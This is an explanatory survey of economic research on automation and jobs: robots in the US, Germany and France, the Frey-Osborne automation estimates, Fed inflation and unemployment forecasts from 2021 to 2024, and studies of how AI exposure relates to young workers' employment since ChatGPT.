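The task model started with a fixed list of tasks, which implied that people would eventually run out of them if machines kept taking more. Jeffrey Lin showed in 2011 that the list keeps growing, by tracing the job titles that the US Census Bureau adds to its index of occupations. The titles added in 1980 included remotely piloted vehicle controller and hypnotherapist. Using the same approach, Autor and his co-authors estimated that more than 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

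Acemoglu and Restrepo added the creation of new tasks to the theory. In their model, automation takes tasks away from people while other changes create tasks that only people can yet do. The demand for labour depends partly on which process is faster. They estimated that the two were roughly in balance from 1950 to 1987, and that automation was faster from 1987 to 2017. They inferred these changes in tasks indirectly, from the share of each industry's income that went to workers.

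With this revision, mainstream economists had a standard model in which technology could reduce the demand for labour as a whole. Cheaper production might still raise spending enough to make up for the lost tasks, as McCulloch had argued in 1821, but this no longer necessarily followed from the model, so economists had to measure the effect.

### Robots in American commuting zones

Industrial robots were a good place to start because they weld, paint and assemble without a human operator, and researchers can count them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They measured exposure much as in the China study, with new robots in place of imports. They used the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries, where adoption was further advanced, as their instrument.

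One extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of people have jobs, there are about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, and 0.2% of them is a little over three, so each robot eliminated about three jobs. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 American jobs.

The job loss per robot was larger locally than nationally. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports 5.6 fewer workers in the local labour market for each robot. The national loss is smaller partly because robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Oregon, where people can spend the savings on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to model trade between local labour markets to estimate the national loss from the local one, and they cautioned that net effects are hard to measure.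 Their 2017 version put the fall in the employment rate at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

The evidence that robots caused the local losses is fairly good. The zones that later got many robots had not been doing worse before 1990, and exposure to robots was only weakly correlated with exposure to Chinese imports, so the study was not just measuring the China shock again. But the data on robots covered only 19 industries, compared with 397 in the study of Chinese imports, and the car industry used more robots than any other. The problem of distant towns sharing the same unmeasured shocks is therefore probably more serious here than in the China research.

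Even if the estimate is right, 400,000 jobs were only about 0.3% of American employment, and far fewer than the 2.0 to 2.4 million attributed to Chinese competition. An economist could accept the study and still think robots had barely affected total employment.

### Germany, France and seventeen countries

Other researchers looked for the same losses elsewhere and often did not find them. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots raised productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points a year and had no clear effect on total hours worked. The share of those hours worked by low-skilled workers fell, however.

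Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied its local labour markets from 1994 to 2014 with a method much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Places with many robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in business services, so total employment did not change. Robots did not make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to different work at the same plant. Factories cut jobs by hiring fewer young people, so a study of laid-off workers, like the one in Pennsylvania, would have found almost no harm.

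The German and American results could both be right, because German employers and unions may have been more willing to retrain people, and German factories exported more of what the robots made. The difference in results shows that economists cannot assume an estimate of three lost jobs per robot in one country will hold in another.

Research on individual firms seemed to contradict the American study more directly. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that 598 of about 55,000 French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms then hired more people than other firms did.

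A firm that buys robots can add workers while its industry loses jobs. In a made-up example, four furniture makers employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and wins so many orders that it needs 110 people, even though each chair takes less labour. The other three lose those orders and shrink to 90 people each. An economist who compares the robot buyer with its rivals will estimate that robots increased employment by 20 jobs, although the industry has gone from 400 jobs to 380.

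Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that French firms that bought robots grew at the expense of competitors, and that the spread of robots went together with lower employment in the industry overall. Firms that buy robots may already have been growing, so even their growth is hard to attribute to the robots.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues disagreed about the industry totals. They used French data on a wider range of automated equipment from 1994 to 2015 and found that employment rose in whole industries as well as in firms, chiefly in industries that faced foreign competition. In the furniture example, if two of the three shrinking rivals are in Italy, French furniture makers employ 200 people both before and after the robots arrive, and they would gain jobs if all three rivals were Italian. So a country may add jobs by automating early, partly because other countries lose them.

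### The 47% alarm

In 2013, while this research was going on, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Their figure was much larger than those from the other research and attracted more attention.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford to judge whether a computer could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce these judgements from nine features of each occupation, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity it needs. The model gave a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

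The 47% therefore reflects experts' judgments of what machines could do in 70 occupations, which a model extended to 702. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would be lost, which would have depended on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and whether new jobs appeared. Many newspapers nevertheless reported the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation. But in a survey of adults' skills and work, only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, which machines handled badly. When Arntz and her co-authors estimated the risk from each person's tasks, the share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%.

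Their objection was sound, and economists should have expected it, since Autor, Levy and Murnane had found that much of the change took place within occupations. But Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities to reach their 9%, so if the experts in Oxford had misjudged what machines could do, both figures would be wrong. The cut-off also exaggerates the gap between the two estimates, because a job whose risk falls from 72% to 68% drops out of the high-risk group.

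American payrolls grew from about 136 million people in 2013 to about 151 million in 2019, while unemployment fell from 7.4% to 3.7%. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) look back at that decade's worries about AI and write that widespread effects on employment have not materialised. This is strong evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2020, but much weaker evidence about Frey and Osborne's own claim. A job can be technically possible to automate for years before anyone finds it worth automating, and their two decades run until 2033.

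### Opinion about total employment

The economists who built these models were often the ones who revised them. Katz helped create the race model in 1992. In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020), Autor, Goldin and Katz reported that rising returns to education explained 75% of the increase in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 38% from 2000 to 2017, and concluded that the model needed additions. Katz has since put the figure for 2000 to 2023 at 33%. Autor helped develop the routine-task model, then wrote in 2022 that AI had overturned one of its two main parts, because a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

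Autor thought that economists' traditional optimism about technology had weakened as their understanding improved. Yet his view on the number of jobs was much like that of the automation commission of 1966. He saw "no compelling historical or contemporary evidence" that technology was leading to a jobless future, and expected rich countries to have more vacancies than workers over the next two decades. He was more worried that many of the jobs would be bad ones. But he also cited a 2017 Clark Center poll in which 35% to 40% of the panel expected robots and AI to increase long-term unemployment substantially.

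Economists had good reasons to change their models faster than their view on total employment. Researchers could test the models against hundreds of occupations, places and groups of workers, and some of the predictions failed. They could make no such comparisons with total national employment, which had kept rising except in recessions. The best estimate of the harm from robots was too small to show up in that total.

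But under the newer theory, the old confidence was justified only if people kept finding new tasks, and Autor acknowledged that new work is much harder to foresee than the jobs machines will take. His own confidence also depended on a judgement about the technology. In work published in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he agreed with experts who did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match people across the whole range of mental work, for some decades. He also thought people would keep their advantage in judgement, creativity and communication.

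## Inflation and unemployment forecasts, 2021 to 2024

Economists spent decades revising their models of computers and work, but most of those who misjudged American inflation in 2021 corrected themselves within a year. Some of the few who had been right about inflation then misjudged unemployment, and their mistake was clear within about two years.

### The bet that inflation would pass

Between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress passed three pandemic relief packages that together cost about 4.5 times as much as the 2009 stimulus, relative to the size of the economy. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) describe the dispute that followed in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Olivier Blanchard, who had studied how states recover from job losses, was one of the economists who warned of inflation.

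The two sides disagreed about the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. Optimists thought it was nearly flat, so that even very low unemployment would hardly raise inflation. They also thought that after three decades of low inflation, people would continue to expect it. Pessimists, including Blanchard and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, thought the spending was so large that the curve might steepen. Workers and firms might then come to expect higher inflation, and wages and prices would push each other up.

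The Fed's policymakers agreed with the optimists. They publish forecasts four times a year, and the table gives the median forecast in each round for the price index that the Fed aims to keep rising at 2% a year. The early forecasts come from AIER, those of September and December 2021 from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), and the later ones from *Part 3* (2022) and *Part 3* (2023) of the Fed's reports to Congress.

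| Forecast made in | Inflation during 2021 | Inflation during 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| March 2022 | | 4.3% |
| June 2022 | | 5.2% |
| September 2022 | | 5.4% |
| December 2022 | | 5.6% |
| **Outcome** | **5.5% to 6%** | **5.5% to 6%** |

The outcomes are ranges because statisticians later revised the data.

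Officials raised their inflation forecast for 2021 quickly, but mostly because the year was passing and they could already see prices rising. Their forecast for 2022 is a better guide to what they believed. Between December 2020 and September 2021, it rose by only 0.3 percentage points, while the forecast for 2021 more than doubled. Throughout that period, they still expected inflation to fall back the following year.

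In December 2021 all 18 Fed policymakers said their inflation forecasts were more uncertain than usual, and 15 thought inflation was more likely to be above their forecasts than below. Yet the highest individual forecast for 2022 was 3.2%, and the Fed's 70% confidence interval, based on the size of past forecasting errors, reached only 3.5%.

The revisions were also too small. AIER pointed out that the Fed had raised its inflation forecast every quarter since June 2020, which makes ten increases in a row by December 2022. Forecasters who make full use of each piece of news should be about as likely to lower their next forecast as to raise it, so they would make ten increases in a row only about once in a thousand times. Some of the run was bad luck, since nobody in 2021 could have forecast the full effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the pattern looks much like that of the economist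 in the Bayes example who revises in the right direction but not far enough.

### Eight months to drop a word

Inflation rose above the Fed's target in the spring of 2021. For the rest of the year officials called it "transitory", meaning that it would fade without much action from them. On 30 November 2021 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, told a Senate committee that it was probably time to stop using the word. Two weeks later the Fed dropped it from its policy statement and published the sharply higher forecasts in the December row. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022. Officials took about eight months to abandon the belief that inflation was transitory and about a year to raise rates, while economists took at least 15 years to revise their views on displaced workers after China joined the World Trade Organization.

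Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Joseph Gagnon of the Peterson Institute, a think tank where several of the early pessimists worked, has tested forecasts against past changes in inflation. In the Mercatus Center's *Joe Gagnon on 25 Years of Excess Unemployment*, he says that neither professional forecasters nor bond markets predict big changes in inflation well, though bond markets adjust quickly once inflation starts to rise.

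It was hard to defend a wrong inflation forecast for long, because the government publishes price indexes every month and hardly any economist disputes them. By the December 2021 meeting, officials knew that prices had risen 5.0% in the year to October (Calculated Risk, 2021). They had also published numerical forecasts for specific dates, so anyone could calculate the error within months. By contrast, economists who believed in 2000 that displaced workers would soon recover had never said how many would recover or by when.

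The mistake was also embarrassing because shoppers noticed the higher prices every week. Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, admitted in a 2022 television interview that she had been wrong about inflation, and economists at the International Monetary Fund published a study of why the Fund had failed to foresee it.

### Five years of high unemployment

Summers, who had been right about inflation, argued in June 2022 that the country would need a lot of unemployment to get rid of it. Mellor (2022), in *5 years at 6% unemployment or 1 year at 10%*, reports the three options he gave: five years of unemployment at 6%, two years at 7.5%, or one year at 10%. If the normal rate is 5%, all three involve the same amount of extra unemployment, because one point above normal for five years, 2.5 points for two years and five points for one year each come to five "point-years".

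Unemployment was then 3.6%. The Fed expected it to rise only to about 4.1% while inflation fell from above 6% to below 3% in 2023 and to near 2% in 2024 (Anstey, 2022, *Larry Summers says unemployment may have to skyrocket toward 6%*). Summers said the Fed was underestimating how serious the situation was.

He reasoned that inflation could not fall until employers competed less fiercely for workers, and that this would require many people to be out of work. Economists disagreed most about the second point.

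### What happens when employers advertise fewer jobs

In 2022 American employers were advertising about two jobs for every unemployed person. The Beveridge curve shows how unemployment usually rises as vacancies fall. Andrew Figura, a Fed economist, and Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, based their version on the flow of people into and out of unemployment. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood of a soft landing?*, give this formula:

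unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f), where f = μ × (vacancies ÷ unemployed people)^σ

- s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month.
- f is the share of unemployed people who find a job each month.
- μ measures how well job seekers suit the jobs on offer.
- σ measures how much extra vacancies help people find work.

Figura and Waller estimated σ at 0.3 from American data for 2009 to 2019. At that value, doubling the number of vacancies per unemployed person raises the share who find a job by only 23%. When employers already have far more vacancies than applicants, withdrawing some of the advertisements hardly hurts anyone looking for work. Solving the formula with their numbers (s at 1.1%, μ at 0.27) gives:

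| Vacancy rate | Unemployment rate | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0%, about the level in mid-2022 | 3.1% | |
| 4.6%, the level before the pandemic | 3.7% | 0.6 points |
| 2.2% | 4.9% | 1.3 points |

The same fall in vacancies raises unemployment twice as much when it starts from a normal labour market. Figura and Waller predicted that a return to a 4.6% vacancy rate would raise unemployment by about one percentage point or less, allowing for other values of σ and μ. They assumed that layoffs would not rise much. If the share of workers losing their jobs rose by half, as it had in the recession of 2007 to 2009, unemployment would rise by more than three points.

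Blanchard, Alex Domash and Summers had argued that unemployment would have to rise significantly and that the chance of avoiding this was essentially zero. They used the same relationship between hiring, vacancies and unemployment, but held the number of hires constant. If firms advertise fewer jobs but hire as many people, more people must be unemployed. Benigno and Eggertsson reproduced this version in *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves* and got an unemployment rate of 5.8% at one vacancy per unemployed person.

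The historical record also seemed to support the pessimists, because vacancies had never fallen so far without a recession. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?* looked at data since 1950 and judged it very unlikely that vacancies would fall sharply without unemployment rising much. Economists within the Federal Reserve system disagreed. The Kansas City Fed's *A slowdown in job vacancies is likely to coincide with higher unemployment* doubted that the Beveridge curve was steep at low unemployment, while the San Francisco Fed's *Finding a Soft Landing along the Beveridge Curve* treated a soft landing, a fall in inflation without a recession, as a real possibility.

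The recent data covered no conditions like those of 2022. The Dallas Fed noted that the vacancy rate never exceeded 5% between 2000 and 2019, and it peaked at 7.2% in 2022. Figura and Waller conceded that they were predicting something unprecedented, but argued that the starting point was also unprecedented.

### What happened to unemployment

By August 2023 the vacancy rate had fallen by just over 20%. In their follow-up, *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of Soft Landings?*, Figura and Waller (2024) report that their formula implied a 0.6-point rise in unemployment. The actual rise was 0.2 points, probably because slightly fewer people than before were losing their jobs. Figura and Waller suggest that employers who had struggled to find staff were reluctant to let them go.

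By June 2024 there were 1.2 vacancies per unemployed person, down from 2 in March 2022. Unemployment was 4.1%, and inflation on the Fed's preferred measure had fallen from nearly 7% to about 2.5%. Unemployment never went above 4.3% in those years, so none of Summers's five point-years occurred.

The soft landing should have changed some economists' views more than others'. If one economist had given it a 5% chance and another 50%, the outcome would be ten times as likely on the second view, and would support that view about as strongly as one and a half of the independent studies in the Bayes example. Blanchard had begun to change his view before the outcome was clear. In June 2023 he and Bernanke wrote that inflation might come down with a limited rise in unemployment if employers and job seekers went back to finding each other as easily as before the pandemic.

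The success of Figura and Waller's forecast is weaker evidence for their theory than it may appear. Benigno and Eggertsson found that the forecast differed from Blanchard, Domash and Summers's mainly because of one number, which measures how strongly hiring depends on vacancies relative to unemployment. Published estimates of this number vary widely. When Benigno and Eggertsson used the same mid-range value in both methods, the two predictions were almost identical. When they swapped the values, Blanchard, Domash and Summers's method predicted a soft landing and Figura and Waller's predicted a hard one.

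Other places provide some independent support for a steep curve. Vacancies also fell from record levels in Britain, Canada and Australia, and Figura and Waller found that unemployment rose only modestly there. Benigno and Eggertsson found that labour markets had also cooled mainly through falling vacancies after the Second World War and during the Korean and Vietnam wars. But they followed each case only until there was about one vacancy per unemployed person. American recessions began at about that point in 1953 and at the end of 1969, which may be why economists who studied whole downturns since 1950 came to the opposite conclusion.

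### Right about inflation, for partly the wrong reasons

Bernanke and Blanchard tried to work out what had caused the inflation. They estimated four equations, for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. They then calculated how much of the inflation in each quarter came from energy prices, food prices, shortages of particular goods, and the number of vacancies per unemployed person.

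Shortages, for example of cars, were the largest cause of inflation in the second quarter of 2021. Energy explained much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022 and much of the fall that followed. The tight labour market, which both sides had been debating, contributed very little at first. In the model, the effect of a jump in energy prices mostly disappears after one quarter, while a permanently tight labour market pushes inflation up slowly for years. Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024) reports that Bernanke and Blanchard later obtained similar results for other countries, where tight labour markets "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff" but mattered more later.

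On this account, the pessimists of 2021 were right that inflation was coming but partly wrong about why, which helps to explain their second mistake. If overheated hiring had caused most of the inflation, ending it would have required a much weaker labour market, but inflation from energy and shortages could largely fade by itself. The Fed was right that low unemployment would not cause much inflation at first, but its inflation forecasts were still badly wrong.

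Benigno and Eggertsson disagree, attributing roughly two-thirds of the surge to demand and one-third to supply. They estimate that the Phillips curve becomes about ten times as steep once vacancies outnumber the unemployed. Bernanke and Blanchard used the average wage of all workers, which rose slowly at first. Benigno and Eggertsson argue that a firm deciding whether to expand cares about the wages it must pay new staff, which rose much faster.

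Both methods have weaknesses. Bernanke and Blanchard measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage". They chose this measure after trying several others because it explained prices best. They also estimated its effect from pandemic data, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Benigno and Eggertsson used only measures that economists relied on before the pandemic, but these leave much of the inflation of spring 2021 unexplained.

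The two accounts are closer than they look from the percentages. Bernanke and Blanchard treat high oil prices and car shortages as price shocks, but they also say that strong demand, fed by government spending and low interest rates, helped cause both. Both pairs find that supply problems mattered most at the beginning and that long-run inflation expectations stayed low. Economists now largely agree on these points, but they still dispute how much of the inflation came through the labour market and how much the Fed could have prevented by raising interest rates sooner.

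By the end of 2021 almost every economist agreed that inflation was high and had lasted longer than expected. Agreement on the cause has taken much longer, because a price index shows how much prices rose, but economists need a model to explain why. The final version of Bernanke and Blanchard's paper (2025) appeared in a journal four years after inflation took off, and other economists still reject its approach. INET's *Bernanke and Blanchard's obsession with the wage-price spiral* is one example.

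## Evidence on AI and employment since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code, in November 2022. Economists have since compared occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, much as they once compared furniture towns with other towns. They have found no sign of job losses across the economy, but they have found a large gap between the two groups of occupations among workers in their early twenties. They disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

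### How economists measure exposure to AI

Most of these studies start from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In 2024 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published ratings, partly produced by OpenAI's GPT-4, of whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. In the version most economists use, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks scores 0.5 if four tasks count fully, two count half and the rest don't count.

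Like Frey and Osborne's 47%, these scores describe what machines could do. They don't show whether anybody uses AI for the work, or whether it replaces workers or helps them. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, therefore publishes data on what people ask Claude to do. It separates conversations in which users hand Claude a task from those in which they work through the task with Claude or learn from Claude. Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, weighted these scores by how much people use Claude for the work.

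The measures can rank the same job very differently. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use.

### Three headline figures for young workers

The best-known study uses records from ADP, a company that handles pay for over 26 million workers at American firms. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published it in August 2025 and have revised it twice. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and sorted occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 scores. Each version had a different headline figure for workers aged 22 to 25.

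| Version | Data to | Exposed group | Comparison group | Adjusted for changes at each firm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Yes | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Yes | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths | Three least exposed fifths | No | 19% |

The three numbers look like a steady trend, but the definition changed before the last one. For the November version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used this equation:

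log(expected number of workers aged 22–25) = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + gap

- The firm-and-group effect allows for the fact that a bank always employs more analysts than cleaners.
- The firm-and-month effect removes anything that changes employment equally across a firm, such as a general hiring freeze.
- The gap is the remaining change in an exposed group's employment since October 2022, relative to the least exposed group.

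They estimated the gap at −0.15 for the most exposed fifth, which is a fall of about 14% because e^−0.15 is 0.86. The 16% in the headline seems to be how much employment would have to rise to close the gap. The August 2025 estimate of −0.117 likewise means a fall of about 11%, not 13%.

The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) uses a simpler calculation. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The gap on this measure was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months.

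The firm-adjusted result has weakened. The three economists matched job titles to exposure scores more accurately and filled in some missing occupations, then applied the August 2025 method to the new data. The gap for the most exposed fifth was only about 5%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the next most exposed fifth, it was about 12% and still statistically significant. With looser rules about which firms to include, the gaps were about 7% and 11% respectively, both significant.

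The 19% figure is easier to understand, but it includes differences between employers. The gap would widen if software companies shrank and care homes grew for reasons unrelated to AI. Anyone who relied on the firm-adjusted result in 2025 should now be less sure that the relative employment of the most exposed young workers fell within firms.

### Who lost ground, and how

Workers over 30 had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

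Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. German factories with many robots had also cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people.

The type of AI use also mattered. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations by what people ask Claude to do, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall of about 10% in employment at ages 22 to 25. The association shrank with age and almost disappeared for workers over 40. Occupations in which people mainly use Claude as an assistant had no such decline. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why the effects of a general slump would depend on how people use a chatbot.

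Base pay followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so they could miss some of the adjustment in pay.

### A smaller gap in national data

ADP's payroll data include too many large firms and too many workers in occupations exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared them with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll data. In the national survey, it fell by only 2 points, with a margin of error ranging from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise.

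| Gap between the most and least exposed fifths, 2022–24 | Payroll sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |

The two sources agree closely about offices but disagree about schools, hospitals and government. Some of the disagreement comes from the Census Bureau's revised population estimates, which changed the weight given to each respondent. Counting every respondent equally raises the national gap to about 5 points. Young office workers in exposed jobs therefore seem to have had real trouble, but applying the payroll gap to the whole country would probably exaggerate the problem.

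### Did the slump begin before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, made the main case against AI as the cause in *Looking for the Ladder*. Using more than 238 million online job advertisements, they found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. It had raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026).

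About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these industries are especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty.

They also argue that employers could not have replaced so many people with AI so quickly. Almost half the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT for companies until that August, and at the end of 2023 fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

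A hiring freeze alone can cause a large fall in employment among the youngest workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65. For a year, employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. At the end of it there are no 22-year-olds, and the 25-year-olds have turned 26. The number aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 25%, from 400 to 300, while the number aged 26 to 30 is still 500. Vacancies for junior and senior jobs did fall roughly in parallel, as this explanation requires.

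Google sells AI, so it benefits if people doubt that AI destroys jobs. But its economists' argument about dates is strong, and anyone can check it.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded that other causes probably explain at least some of the fall before 2024, because the decline became noticeable only in 2024 once they adjusted for changes at each firm. They did not accept that interest rates were the main cause. Employment in occupations exposed to AI is estimated to be less sensitive to interest rates than employment in other occupations, because construction workers, for example, are very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at 18 points.

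That adjustment may not be very informative, because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly capture how interest rates affect industries that make goods. A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked in 2023 and began to fall. The ageing effect could last for a few years if hiring stayed low, but then something must have kept hiring low in exposed occupations in particular. Interest rates therefore explain the start of the slump much better than its continued worsening in 2026.

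### Pandemic hiring, remote work and degrees

Employers may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected for it. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to attribute to overhiring. The gap is also about the same size without computer occupations, where the hiring boom attracted the most attention.

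Remote work is another possible cause of weak junior hiring, because new recruits learn less when their colleagues are at home. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same test on payroll records and found the opposite, that AI exposure mattered more and remote work less. Neither result should change an economist's view much until somebody explains why the data sets differ.

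Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, cutting the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is the better estimate. But AI is especially good at the book knowledge that degrees teach, so the adjustment may remove part of its effect. Autor, Dorn and Hanson made the same point about adjusting for house prices when estimating the effect of Chinese imports.

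Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults than for other workers at every level of education. That is hard to attribute to AI, because people without degrees are less likely to work in occupations exposed to it. St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes the problem to employers hiring and firing few people, which hurts those looking for a first job. But the same bank's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes 45% of the fall in young workers' employment rate, and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate, to AI-related changes in demand.

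Canada has a similar problem. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, calculated that weak hiring rather than layoffs accounted for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment. It also estimated that young Canadians were finding jobs at close to the lowest rate in a generation. Neither figure shows why employers were hiring less.

### Workers and firms that actually use AI

Danish data can show whether the firms that stopped hiring had adopted AI, which exposure scores can't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

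Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but this gap already existed before ChatGPT. Workers in Germany who used pencils also earned more, for a similar reason. After ChatGPT's release, neither earnings nor hours changed noticeably for users relative to non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The original version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), had ruled out effects larger than 1%.

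Work did change in other ways. About 17% of users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs. The new tasks fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory that technology creates tasks as well as removing them.

Young Danes' employment also weakened in several exposed occupations, and the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers faster than other workplaces did. The margin of error allows for an extra fall of at most a third of a percentage point at the workplaces that encouraged it. Multiplying that by their 43% share of all workplaces gives 0.14 points, so adoption could explain less than a quarter of the decline.

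This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, at least in Denmark up to 2024. The comparison would miss employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, since they might not have adopted it yet. It would also miss job losses at non-adopters if firms that used AI took business from them, although Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such losses should be small when adopters have barely changed. The records also end in 2024, when the firm-adjusted American decline was only becoming noticeable.

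Evidence on American firms is less convincing. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites a study in which firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10% over the next two years. As with the French firms that bought robots, these firms may already have been growing or may have taken business from rivals. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

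### Why national figures have hardly moved

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University looked for wider disruption by tracking how fast Americans were moving between occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by two of them, reports that the labour market was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The later Brookings review reports that the mix of occupations had changed over three years at about the same pace as after 1984, when computers were being commercialised, and after 1996, when the internet was.

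Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. SIEPR extended their analysis into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Massenkoff and McCrory also found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they did find tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. Anthropic later corrected a chart in their paper that had swapped the hiring rates of exposed and unexposed workers.

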